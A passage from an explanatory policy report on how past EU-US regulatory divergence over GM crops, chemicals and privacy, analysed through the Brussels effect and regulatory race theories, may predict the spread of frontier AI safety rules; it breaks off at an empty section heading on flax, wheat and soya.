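# What past transatlantic regulatory divergence predicts for frontier AI safety rules

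## What do rules on GM crops, chemicals and privacy have to do with frontier AI?

Transatlantic regulatory divergence is a lasting difference between European Union and United States rules for the same product or practice. The best-known cases concern genetically modified (GM) crops, industrial chemicals and personal data. In each case, Europe ended up with the stricter law, large companies did business on both sides of the Atlantic, and other governments had to decide whose rules to follow, if anyone's. A similar gap now exists for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which their developers sell worldwide. The EU has binding safety rules for these systems, while in the United States a few states have such rules and Congress has passed none. The AI rules are too new to show how widely they will spread, but the older cases have run for decades and provide the closest available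 evidence.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, while a narrower system might only read X-rays. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, so legislators need a more stable definition. Most define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, and some add a test of the developer's revenue or costs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU's category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", starts at a lower amount of computation than the American ones. EU officials can also decide to include a smaller model. The harms that concern legislators on both sides of the Atlantic include biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and, in most of the laws, loss of human control over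 the model.

Developers of frontier models face similar duties in Europe and in the American states that have passed laws. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes as they stood in June 2026 and found that all nine include four obligations. Developers must write a safety framework (their account of how they assess and limit severe risks), assess the risks of their models, take measures against those risks, and publish the framework, with redactions where necessary. In Europe the duties come from the AI Act of 2024, and a voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 tells developers how to meet them. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Illinois has since adopted the same template and added compulsory independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the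 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The federal government has only a voluntary scheme, under which companies let officials examine models before release. The EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, but neither side requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

### The three earlier splits

In 1986 the White House decided that GM crops needed no new law and divided their oversight among existing agencies, reasoning that regulation should depend on the finished product rather than the breeding technique. The EU took the opposite view in 1990, adopting a directive that regulated crops because they were genetically modified. Companies had to submit a risk assessment before any field trial and apply again before sale, and any member state could object. By about 2000 the EU had licensed nine GM crops and the US Department of Agriculture had approved fifty, according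 to the political scientists Lynch and Vogel in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*. *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), reported that about 90 percent of American maize, cotton and soy fields grew GM varieties by 2014, while the EU had approved only one GM plant for its farmers to grow.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market and left it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk. Since 2007, the EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) has required companies to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year and to supply the safety data themselves. Congress strengthened the American law in 2016, and the EPA must now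 make a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale. The agency still has to show that a chemical already on the market poses an unreasonable risk before it can restrict it.

Privacy followed a different course because the United States has never had a general federal privacy law. The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has covered almost all handling of personal data by companies and public bodies since May 2018. Federal law in the United States developed by sector instead, with separate statutes in the 1990s for health records, children's data online and financial records. California passed the first broad state privacy law in June 2018.

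### Who has to prove what, and when

A government can require a regulator's approval before a product is sold, or it can let firms sell the product and act after harm through recalls, bans and lawsuits. Europe and the US both require approval for medicines, but they regulate cars differently. European regulators approve each model before the maker may sell it, a procedure known as type approval. American makers certify their own vehicles, the federal regulator can recall defective ones, and injured customers can sue. The threat of lawsuits partly substitutes for prior approval, so the American method is stricter than it may seem. IRGC points out that American chemical companies had reason to watch for harm even when they kept within the EPA's limits, since a court could still hold them liable.

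The burden of proof, which is separate from timing, determines what happens when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous. If the regulator bears the burden, an untested product stays on sale because the regulator has no data to use against it, but if the maker bears it, the product stays off the market until the maker has tested it. Under the 1976 chemicals law, the EPA received notice before sale but still bore the burden. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before it began to make a new substance, but it had to hand over only the data it already held. The EPA could not order further tests without good evidence of a high risk, and it often needed the tests to get that evidence.

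The precautionary principle addresses the same gap in knowledge by allowing regulators to act against a suspected danger before science has settled how great it is. The EU added the principle to the environmental part of its treaty in 1992 but did not define it. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) then explained how the European Commission meant to use it. Officials must first have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and a scientific evaluation must have failed to establish the risk with enough certainty. Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and open to revision as the science improves. The Commission added that the right response is sometimes to start a research project or do nothing.

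That is much milder than the popular version, in which Europe bans whatever nobody has proved safe. In most cases, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, European consumers must still show that a product on the market is dangerous. Producers bear the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, and officials may shift it to them elsewhere only case by case. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle, and reported that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. Critics can fairly reply that such a loose principle lets politicians justify almost any decision.

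The idea has also come up in the United States. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which developers would release powerful AI models only "after they've been proven safe", which would have fully reversed the burden of proof. According to CSIS, the order that followed in June made the checks voluntary.

### Regulations, federal statutes and state laws

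An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, while a directive sets a result and leaves each state to write its own law to achieve it. Europe's GM rules began as a directive, and national governments used the discretion it gave them. REACH, the GDPR and the AI Act are regulations.

In the United States, a federal statute applies nationwide, and agencies such as the EPA usually write the detailed rules under it. A state law covers business done in that state, but where Congress has not legislated, a rule in a state as large as California can affect every company that sells nationally. Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended that Congress do this for AI.

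Europe's American counterparts were therefore federal agencies on GM crops and chemicals, but are mostly states on privacy and frontier AI. The states also influence one another, and in March 2026 New York amended its AI law to align it with California's, an example of what IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, calls the "Sacramento Effect".

### Is Europe always the stricter side?

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the United States was generally the more cautious regulator, the reverse of the pattern in these cases. Lynch and Vogel argue, in a paper prepared for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, that American health, safety and environmental standards in that period were stricter than those of most European countries in virtually every case that allows a direct comparison. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals. After a 1962 law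 tightened drug approval, new medicines typically reached German and British patients years before American ones. The EPA banned the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, while British authorities, who had the same evidence, allowed both. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead on the ground that regulators may act before the threatened harm occurs, which is essentially the precautionary principle. One British journalist remembered the Americans going from one scare to the next, seemingly at random.

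Europe then became the stricter side. It banned growth hormones in beef, restricted GM food and made manufacturers responsible for their products as waste, while the United States did none of these things at the federal level. Europeans had complained about American fuel economy standards and a ban on tuna imports, but for rules made after the mid-1980s, Americans usually complained about European ones. Lynch and Vogel attribute the change to the EU's growing powers, the spread of environmental politics beyond northern Europe, and a run of official failures, above all over mad cow disease, that made the public lose trust in European regulators. If they are right, strictness depends more on recent politics than on fixed national temperament, and the stricter side can change again.

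IRGC rejects even this limited pattern. Its report began as a study for the European Parliament's trade committee, which had reason to ask whether a trade deal with the US would weaken European protections. The study compared rules in fourteen cases across food, cars, chemicals and medicines. The table groups its findings as of 2017.

| Sector | Stricter in Europe | Stricter in the United States | Similar, converging or mixed |
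|---|---|---|---|
| Food | GM foods; hormones in beef; antibiotics in livestock | Mad cow disease; pesticide residues; trans fats; unpasteurised dairy; choking hazards | Organic food; chlorine-washed poultry |
| Cars | None | Exhaust pollutants | Crash safety |
| Chemicals | None | None | REACH and the American law, both precautionary in parts |
| Medicines | None | None | Licensing |

Some of these verdicts are out of date. The EU adopted its own limit on trans fats in 2019, for instance. But the American examples are hard to dismiss. The United States banned imports of British cattle in 1989, seven years before the European Commission stopped Britain from exporting its beef. From 1999 American regulators turned away blood donors who had spent long periods in Britain, when transmission of the human form of mad cow disease through blood was only theoretical. They accepted losing roughly one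 donor in twenty when they tightened the rule in 2002. The EU had no such rule, though several member states did.

Other cases show that which side is stricter depends on the risk in question. American processors may wash chicken in chlorine to kill salmonella, while the EU forbids the wash and tries to remove infected birds earlier in production. American limits on soot and nitrogen oxides kept most diesel cars out, while European policy favoured cutting carbon dioxide, which helped diesel.

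IRGC warns against counting the cases in the table, since the researchers chose them for their prominence in trade. It also summarises earlier work that provides better evidence, based on a random sample of risk regulations from 1970 onwards. On average, Europe and the United States were about equally precautionary, and after 1990 an index of relative precaution moved towards Europe by less than 6 percent. This is strong evidence against the claim that Europe became the stricter side in general. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Europe became stricter on some prominent new technologies, because an average over many risks can stay almost the same even when a few commercially important rules change a great deal. GM crops, chemicals and privacy are among those prominent cases, so they are useful for studying what happens when Europe is the stricter side, but they are poor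 evidence that it usually is.

### Three claims to test

People disagree about what happens once European and American rules diverge, and the histories of GM crops, chemicals and privacy bear on three claims. The first is that strict rules spread. Companies may apply a large market's strict rules to everything they sell, or foreign legislatures may copy those rules into their own law, and either can happen without the other. This claim is the core of what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect.

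Another claim is that governments compete through regulation. They may relax their rules to attract industry, a race to the bottom, or tighten them to please voters, a race to the top. Lynch and Vogel describe a race to the top within the United States in 1970, when President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie tried to outdo each other with ever tougher limits on car exhaust. IRGC found neither kind of race between the EU and the United States in its cases, though it did not set out to look for them.

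The remaining claim is that firms' responses depend on what each option costs them. They can sell one product everywhere that meets the strictest rule, make different versions for different markets, or stay out of the strict market. Firms don't always end up with a single global product. Car manufacturers would prefer one, but they still build different versions for Europe and America. One industry study cited by IRGC put the extra cost at three to four billion dollars a year.

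## What do the Brussels effect and regulatory race theories predict?

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel explained how strict rules can spread through trade. He called the mechanism the California effect, after California, which has strict environmental and consumer rules and a market too large for most manufacturers to give up. A carmaker that wants to sell there must meet the state's limits on exhaust. Once it has paid to redesign its engines, it can save money by fitting them to the cars it sells elsewhere. It also gains if other governments adopt the same limits, because its rivals must then bear the same expense.

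Campaigners and companies can therefore end up lobbying for the same law. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, call such alliances coalitions of Baptists and bootleggers, after the preachers and illegal distillers who both liked bans on alcohol sales. They also explain where the effect should stop. Steel from a clean furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a dirty one, so a country that limits furnace smoke gives foreign steelmakers no reason to fit filters. The same pattern appears within the European Union, where greener members pulled common standards for cars and energy efficiency up towards their own, while common limits on factory pollution often settled near what most members already had. Even for cars, trade alone was not enough, and the EU's institutions had to legislate.

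### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU spreads its rules to the world as California does to other American states, without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. The EU has an advantage over California because Congress can override a state's rules, while no outside government can override the EU's. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, lists five conditions that must all hold for a market to spread its rules this way.

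The size of a market determines how much a foreign company loses by staying out of it. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars hardly affected them. Japanese and Korean carmakers had many European customers, and they adapted to the directive.

Regulatory capacity is the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them. If a country requires electric kettles to switch off when they boil dry, but nobody tests them and customs officers cannot turn back a bad shipment, importers can ignore the rule however many kettles the country buys. Bradford thought a lack of regulatory capacity would keep fast-growing Asian economies from becoming global rule-makers for some time.

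The government must also want strict standards. Suppose Europe allows one part in a thousand of a softener in plastic toys and the United States allows two. A toy that meets the European limit is then legal in both places. If the United States is stricter about small parts that can choke a child, a company that sells one toy worldwide has to meet both the European softener limit and the American small-parts rule, which makes the toy safer than either government requires.

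Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule applies to inelastic targets, meaning people or things that cannot escape it by moving. Parents in Lyon buy breakfast cereal in or near Lyon, so a cereal company must follow European food rules or lose those customers. A tax on share trades is easier to avoid, because a bank can book the trade in another financial centre. Bradford attributes much of the EU's influence to its regulation of consumer goods, and says American regulators in recent decades concentrated on finance, where firms can move their business elsewhere.

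A company that cannot avoid the European rule may still apply it only in Europe. The effect therefore also requires non-divisibility, meaning that the company cannot cheaply treat its markets separately. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that this condition is the most important analytically in her theory. Film distributors could divide the market for DVDs, since region codes let them sell different versions on different continents. Mergers are at the other extreme. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the American authorities had cleared it. The two firms could not merge on only one side of the Atlantic, so the European decision stopped the deal everywhere.

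Most products lie somewhere in between, and the cost of running two production lines usually decides whether a company follows one standard everywhere. Some companies could sell different versions in different markets but prefer not to, because they do not want to tell some customers that others get better protection. Technical obstacles to dividing markets may also disappear. Bradford wrote that Google could not separate its European data from the rest, but she warned that engineers might later find a way. If technology makes it cheaper to produce many versions of a product, the Brussels effect should weaken.

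### From company practice to foreign law

Bradford calls it the de facto Brussels effect when companies voluntarily follow an EU rule abroad, and the de jure effect when foreign legislatures adopt the rule. She links the two through lobbying. An American exporter that has converted all its production to a European standard bears a cost at home that a purely domestic rival avoids. If Congress adopts the standard, the rival must pay too, while the exporter pays nothing extra. Exporters therefore have reason to lobby for the standard and domestic rivals to lobby against it, so the outcome depends on which group has more political influence.

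Bradford says companies often adapt to EU rules while their home governments keep their own. Legislators there may even have less reason to act, since their citizens already get the stricter product.

There is little evidence of the lobbying link for EU rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) report that the link is common for American and Californian rules, but that researchers have shown it for only one EU rule, a voluntary environmental management scheme called EMAS. They add that a foreign government may copy an EU law because it thinks the text is a good template, because the EU promotes its rules in international bodies, or because the EU makes trade depend on them. None of these routes requires companies to have changed anything beforehand, so a copied law does not prove that market forces spread it.

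The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf objects to loose use of the term for a related reason. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, counts four different things that people call the Brussels effect:

- EU law that directly binds companies abroad
- imitation by foreign legislatures
- voluntary adoption by companies
- the spread of EU standards through international agreements and technical bodies

An American website that follows the GDPR for its French visitors is complying with a law that directly binds it. Bradford's market mechanism is at work only if the site gives its American visitors the same rights. Greenleaf likewise treats foreign laws modelled on the GDPR as imitation by legislatures rather than voluntary adoption by companies.

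### Races to the bottom and to the top

The idea of a race to the bottom comes from American company law. A company may register in any state and do business in all the others, and states earn money from registrations. They therefore competed to offer rules that managers liked, and Delaware won. Critics of globalisation applied the same reasoning to countries. If one government tightens its pollution limits, factory owners can move somewhere with looser ones, and other governments keep their limits loose, or loosen them, to attract the factories.

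This argument assumes that complying is expensive, that moving is cheap, and that governments will give up protection to win investment. Vogel and Kagan reviewed the research and found little support for the first two assumptions in environmental policy. Pollution control was a modest cost for most firms, and strict rules had little effect on where they built. American investment in polluting industries abroad grew faster in rich countries, which usually have stricter rules, than in poorer ones. *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* (Holzinger and Sommerer, 2011) examined environmental standards in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top.

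Fear of losing investment can still hold a government back, even if no firm would have left. Rising standards don't rule this out, because nobody can observe how strict the rules would have been without that fear. Vogel and Kagan accept this limit on the evidence. They also cite Spar and Yoffie, who think a race to the bottom is most likely when products are nearly identical, costs differ widely between countries, and firms can move without abandoning large investments.

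Besides pleasing voters, governments may have commercial reasons to race to the top. Exporters may ask for stricter rules, as in the California effect, and strict rules can also attract business. When a leading financial centre raised the capital that banks must hold, other countries had reason to follow because investors preferred well-protected banks. This argument can hold even when firms are free to move, but only if they or their customers value the protection.

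Direct tests of the California effect have given mixed results. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with it among developing countries that export cars and car parts to places with stricter emission limits. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied total pollution-control spending in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Both findings could hold if rules spread through traded products, since much of the spending in the American study was to control pollution from factories rather than from the products they sold.

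The two race theories can make opposite predictions about the same event. Suppose Belgium tightens its rules on paint. On the race-to-the-bottom view, paint factories move abroad and other governments keep their rules lax to attract them. On the California view, paint companies change their recipes and then ask other governments to adopt the Belgian rule. The theories disagree because the first focuses on factories, which can leave Belgium, and the second on Belgian customers, who stay. A company can escape a limit on factory fumes by moving, but a limit on the paint's ingredients applies to any factory that sells in Belgium, even one in Morocco. A law that limits both could drive factories out while spreading the safer recipe.

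Bradford's theory also differs from the race to the top because she expects many other governments to do nothing. They have no reason to compete if companies already apply the EU rule everywhere. The ten essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* likewise report both movement towards stricter rules and continuing differences between countries.

### The firm's choice as a formula

All these theories depend on what companies do when a large market adopts a strict rule. Siegmann and Anderljung break the choice into two decisions, whether to stay in the strict market and, if so, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. A simplified version of their comparison needs four amounts:

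- P is the profit the firm makes in the strict market before it pays for compliance.
- F is the fixed cost of meeting the rule there.
- c is the extension cost, which is what the firm loses by applying the rule in markets that do not demand it. It includes extra costs per unit and sales lost to cheaper rivals.
- D is the differentiation cost, the price of keeping two versions. It includes duplicate production and the work of checking which customer should get which version.

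The firm leaves the strict market if P is less than F plus the smaller of c and D. Otherwise, it complies worldwide if c is below D and splits its product if D is below c. Its profit from selling the ordinary version elsewhere is the same in every case, so that profit doesn't affect the choice.

In this example, a toymaker faces a ban on a plastic softener. The last three columns show its gain or loss under each choice, and all amounts are in millions of euros a year.

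| P | F | c | D | Comply worldwide | Split the product | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 21 | 15 | 0 | Comply worldwide |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 | Split |
| 12 | 5 | 25 | 10 | −18 | −3 | 0 | Leave |

In the first row, the substitute softener is cheap, so the toymaker saves 6 million by using it everywhere instead of running two lines. In the second, the substitute is so expensive that using it worldwide would wipe out the company's European profit, so it keeps a separate European toy. In the third, the European market is too small to cover the cost of even the cheaper way of complying.

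Raising P from 30 to 300 in the second row would not change the result, because P does not appear in the comparison between c and D. A large market can make firms comply within its borders without making them comply elsewhere. Its size affects compliance elsewhere only indirectly, through its share of a firm's sales. If most of the firm's customers are in Europe, the stricter rule raises costs on few sales outside it, so c is small. A low c can also prevent exit. If c were 4 in the third row, the toymaker would stay, comply worldwide and keep 3 million.

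Bradford's conditions fit into the same comparison. Large markets with customers who cannot leave raise P, strict standards create F and c, and non-divisibility means a high D. The firm faces this choice only if regulators have the capacity to enforce the rule, since without inspections and penalties the firm could ignore it even in Europe.

### Fighting the rule

Firms can also try to weaken or remove the rule through lobbying, lawsuits, or complaints that their governments bring at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They can combine this fourth strategy with any of the others. In the formula, blocking the rule before it takes effect is worth 9 million a year to the toymaker in the first row, 15 million in the second and 12 million in the third. The company should be willing to spend up to that amount multiplied by its chance of success.

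The incentive can change after the rule takes effect. Once the toymaker in the first row has paid the fixed cost, repeal would save it only the 4 million extension cost, while a matching law at home would raise its domestic rivals' costs but not its own. It may therefore stop fighting the rule in Brussels and start lobbying for it at home. A company that has split its product has no such reason. If all its other markets adopted the rule, the toymaker in the second row would save 10 million on separate versions but could lose up to 25 million on sales in those markets. Lobbying should therefore spread rules abroad only where the de facto effect has already occurred.

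Bradford doubts that countries achieve much by fighting EU rules. WTO rules do not cover many of the relevant subjects, and a country that wins a case receives only permission to retaliate. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing such a case and accepted American sanctions. But it partly backed down in another of her examples. It planned to make airlines buy emission permits for the whole of any flight that took off or landed in Europe. Airlines could not divide a flight at the border, and this non-divisibility extended the rule's reach, which gave more governments a reason to oppose it. Foreign governments protested and threatened to buy fewer Airbus planes, and in 2013 the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

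### Which AI systems can companies split?

Siegmann and Anderljung applied these theories to AI most fully. They analysed the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices. Duties for general-purpose models were added only in the final 2024 law, so Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts about such models were conditional.

Their main addition to Bradford's theory concerns when in development a company must create two versions, which they call forking. A developer collects data, trains a model on it, adjusts the model for particular uses and finally builds the interface that customers see. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine comes last, so a company can cheaply show it only to Europeans. Tesla made a similarly late change when it reduced the functions of its Autopilot driving system in Europe through a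 software update and left cars elsewhere alone. A rule about training data applies at the start, and two versions might mean training two models. Early forking therefore means a high D, since by one estimate the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost 4.6 million dollars, and newer models cost far more.

The extension cost also depends on the duty. Software costs little to distribute, but if a rule requires people to check what a system does, a company needs more checkers as it gains customers. Siegmann and Anderljung compare this with content moderation at Facebook, which employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators, according to one 2021 report.

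They estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at at least 15 percent, enough to keep most large companies selling there. They expected companies to extend EU rules abroad for medical devices and, less confidently, for software that manages workers. They expected little effect on credit scoring or government systems, since suppliers in those markets seldom work across borders. They thought companies might also extend the rules to general-purpose models if compliance required changes to the original training. They thought the US Congress was unlikely to copy EU law but considered some imitation by American states plausible, especially in California.

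*The EU AI Act will have global impact*, by Alex Engler of Brookings, had made a more sceptical forecast shortly before. Engler argues that code is much easier to vary than a factory's conveyor belt, which is expensive to duplicate. He expects a European rule to change LinkedIn's recommendation systems everywhere, because they learn from a single worldwide network of users. But a company that builds separate hiring tools for each client, language and region can follow the rule for its European clients only. He expects many firms to do so whenever a duty requires work on each system, such as cleaning data or paying people to supervise.

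Siegmann and Anderljung agree with Engler about platforms like LinkedIn if the rule requires deep changes, but they disagree with him about the chatbot notice. Engler expects most websites to display it worldwide because adding it is trivial, while they point out that showing it only to Europeans is nearly as easy. Because c and D are both close to zero, the formula gives no clear answer, and the result depends on whether customers elsewhere come to expect the notice.

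For general-purpose models, Engler's argument applies better to features than to the model. A developer trains one expensive model for all countries, much as LinkedIn runs one network, but it can switch functions on and off by country. Whether an EU safety duty spreads beyond the EU should therefore depend on which part of the product it affects. Developers' conduct since the EU duties took effect in 2025 provides the first evidence on this, and the older cases provide a much longer record.

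### What the theories predict for crops, chemicals and privacy

- Companies should apply the European rule worldwide when separate versions cost more than extending it, and should split their products when separation is cheaper. Widespread splitting of products that are expensive to separate would count against the theory.
- Exporters with large European sales should adapt first. Firms that sell little in Europe should ignore the rule or leave.
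- If Bradford's lobbying link works, companies should change before foreign laws do, and those that have changed should ask for the rule at home. Laws that appear without such requests must have spread by another route, such as imitation or pressure from the EU.
- Companies that keep separate versions should oppose the European rule at home.
- Rules about what a product contains should travel further than rules about how firms make it.
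- A race to the bottom would show up as governments loosening their rules, or openly holding back, to attract producers from Europe. It should be most visible where production can move easily and the rule adds a lot to its cost.
- A race to the top would show up as governments tightening their rules in answer to one another. If companies change worldwide and other governments do nothing, that would support Bradford's de facto effect without supporting a race.
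- The spread should weaken as companies find cheaper ways to separate their markets, even if the European rule stays the same.

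## Did Europe's restrictions on GM crops change farming and law elsewhere?

Europe's restrictions led Canada's flax industry to destroy a GM variety that Canadian regulators had approved, and they were one reason Monsanto, then the largest seller of GM seed, shelved a GM wheat. They did not stop American farmers from planting GM maize and soya, and neither the United States nor Canada copied the European approval system. All these crops faced the same European rules, so the outcomes must have differed because of the crops themselves and the trade in them.

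### From similar approvals to a halt

American and European laws on GM crops rested on different principles from 1990, but at first this did little harm to trade. *Busy Bees, Zero Tolerance, Foregone Trade and Inhibited Investment* (Kerr and Hobbs, 2012) describes the two approval systems as similar until the late 1990s, with too little difference in decisions and timing to disrupt shipments much. For example, the EU licensed imports of herbicide-tolerant soya in 1996, the year American farmers began to plant it commercially.

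European opposition then grew, and approvals stopped. The United States and Canada dated the halt from October 1998, but a WTO panel later found that it ran from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. Kerr and Hobbs write that the European Commission declared a moratorium, but the panel found that nobody had formally adopted one. Five member states, the Commission, or both had kept every pending application from reaching a decision, according to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), a summary on a United Nations treaty portal. The EU denied before the panel that any moratorium existed.

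European officials intended the halt to last until they had better rules, which the EU adopted in 2003 and applied from April 2004. Under these rules, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the science, but the Commission and the member states decide and may consider other factors. Food made from GM crops needs a label, even refined oil with no modified DNA left in it. Each business that handles GM produce must also tell the next business what it is passing on, so that officials can trace it.

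The EU approves GM crops separately for food and feed, which determines what foreign farmers can sell to Europe, and for cultivation, which determines what European farmers can grow. Sources often confuse the two. Approvals for food and feed resumed in 2004. By December 2010 the EU counted 34 authorisations since August 2003, according to a news item from the WTO (2010), though the United States complained that the EU had approved nothing since August 2010. Approval for cultivation took longer. In March 2010 the Commission let farmers plant Amflora, a potato bred for industrial starch by the German company BASF, five years after BASF applied. Kerr and Hobbs treat Amflora as the first new product to pass through the revised system, but it was only the first approved for cultivation. An EU court annulled the approval in 2013, leaving one variety of maize as the only GM crop European farmers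 could plant.

### What the WTO panel ruled

The United States and Canada began their case in May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. The panel postponed its report several times and published it in September 2006, according to the US Trade Representative's chronology, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The case centered on the WTO's agreement on health and plant protection measures, which lets a country restrict imports if it has scientific grounds and has assessed the risk. If the evidence is insufficient, the country may restrict them temporarily while it looks for more.

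The panel found against the EU on two main points. First, the agreement requires governments to complete approval procedures without undue delay, and the EU had broken that duty through its general halt and its handling of 24 of the 27 individual applications in dispute. Second, six member states had banned EU-approved GM products without carrying out proper risk assessments. They could not rely on the exception for insufficient evidence, because the EU's own scientific committees had found enough evidence to assess the risks.

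The panel did not rule on whether GM products were safe, whether they were equivalent to conventional ones, or whether Europe could require approval before sale, according to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report. In its final report, published by the WTO, the panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is part of international law. The case did not cover the new rules on labelling and tracing. Gruère (2006), in *An Analysis of Trade Related International Regulations of Genetically Modified Food*, reported that American observers expected a second dispute over those rules, but the United States never brought one.

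The ruling therefore required Europe to reach decisions, but not to approve anything. The panel made no recommendation on the general halt, which had already ended. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed a month later to suspend the request, and USTR still lists the case as pending. The threat of a ruling may have hurried the EU in 2003 and 2004, but the ruling came two years after approvals resumed. This fits Bradford's doubt that governments achieve much by fighting EU rules at the WTO.

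### How a trace of unapproved grain stops a ship

Asynchronous approval occurs when one jurisdiction has licensed a product but another that imports it has not. For most goods, this would block only the unlicensed product, but for grain it can also block products that both sides have licensed.

The cause is bulk transport. A farmer tips a load into a local silo, where it mixes with grain from many other farms. Trains take the mixture to a port, where a terminal loads it onto a ship. The silos, wagons and conveyors still hold some kernels from earlier crops. Exporters cannot remove all of these kernels at a price buyers would pay. Importing countries therefore set tolerances for foreign material, as they do for insect parts, and test samples from each shipment.

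The EU's tolerance for GM material in conventional grain depends on whether it has approved the GM variety. Accidental mixing of an approved variety needs no label up to 0.9 percent, and above that level the cargo may still enter with one. The tolerance for unapproved varieties is zero. A ship carrying 50,000 tonnes of conventional soya could therefore bring in up to 450 tonnes of approved GM soya without a label, but a detectable trace of unapproved maize could keep out the entire cargo. In 2009 European authorities turned away American soya of EU-approved varieties because it contained traces of an unapproved GM maize.

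No laboratory can prove that a cargo contains no GM material, so a limit of zero means the smallest amount the current test can detect. A more sensitive test makes the rule stricter without any decision by legislators. Kerr and Hobbs point out that this gives testing companies a reason to keep improving their tests, since each advance creates new customers.

Kerr and Hobbs also searched the GM Contamination Register, a database of incidents in which unauthorised GM material turned up in other products. They found 223 cases worldwide between 1997 and 2010, 141 of them in Europe. Europe's share probably reflects its testing and its zero tolerance for unapproved material, since countries that don't look for such material will seldom report it.

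### Triffid flax

The University of Saskatchewan developed a GM flax called Triffid in the late 1980s to grow in soil containing residues of certain weedkillers. Canada approved it in stages between 1996 and 1998, and seed growers had about 5,000 tonnes of it by the end of 1997. European companies that made paint and linoleum from Canadian flax warned they would stop buying it if farmers grew Triffid commercially.

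The Canadian industry gave way. According to Ryan and Smyth (2012), it had the stored seed crushed, the meal fed to Canadian livestock and the oil sent for industrial use. The university's breeding centre burned its own stock. Canada cancelled the variety's registration in 2001 at the developers' request. Farmers had never grown Triffid commercially, and the industry thought the matter was closed.

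In July 2009 a Canadian flax shipment tested positive in Europe for a GM marker, and in September a German company found Triffid, a GM flax, in its baked goods and cereals. Contaminated flax had been reaching Europe unnoticed for a decade because no test for Triffid had existed. The EU, which had been taking about 70 percent of Canada's flax exports, immediately stopped imports.

In October 2009 Canadian and European officials agreed on a testing protocol. Exporters had to test one sample for every 5,000 bushels, and they could not ship flax to Europe if it contained 0.01 percent or more of the GM variety Triffid. That limit was ninety times stricter than the 0.9 percent labelling threshold. By September 2011, 548 of 10,982 lots had tested positive, or about 5 percent. Flax that passed in Canada could still fail in Europe, and about a fifth of Canadian flax failed at EU ports in the last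 six months of 2009. The Flax Council of Canada traced the problem to two conventional varieties from the same breeding centre, whose seed had picked up traces of Triffid.

Canadian exports to the EU fell by 51 percent from the previous crop year. Kerr and Hobbs put the trade loss for 2009 at more than $110 million, most of it borne by European industrial users who had no other supplier. Ryan and Smyth estimate that extra costs, such as testing and delayed ships, came to about C$29 million in Canada by 2011, and they cite a figure of more than C$50 million for the EU. *The European Union policy of zero tolerance* (2011), a master's thesis from the University of Saskatchewan, also found that the policy cost the EU more than it cost Canada. The amounts differ because they measure different things, but all three sources indicate that the EU's rule was expensive for Europe itself.

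The EU had never assessed Triffid flax, so it had made no finding of harm. Traces of it could become legal only with EU approval, and no company had reason to pay for approval of an obsolete variety. The testing therefore went on for almost 17 years. The Canadian Grain Commission's *Protocols for Canadian flaxseed shipments* gives 1 May 2026 as the date the requirement ended. By then, laboratories had found no positive sample in 13 years, according to Syngenta's *Canada-EU Flaxseed Testing Protocol to End May 1*. In 2025 the EU bought about 32 percent of Canada's flax exports by value. Canada had lost some of the market to growers in Russia and Ukraine, and other causes may have contributed.

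### Why flax and wheat differed from soya

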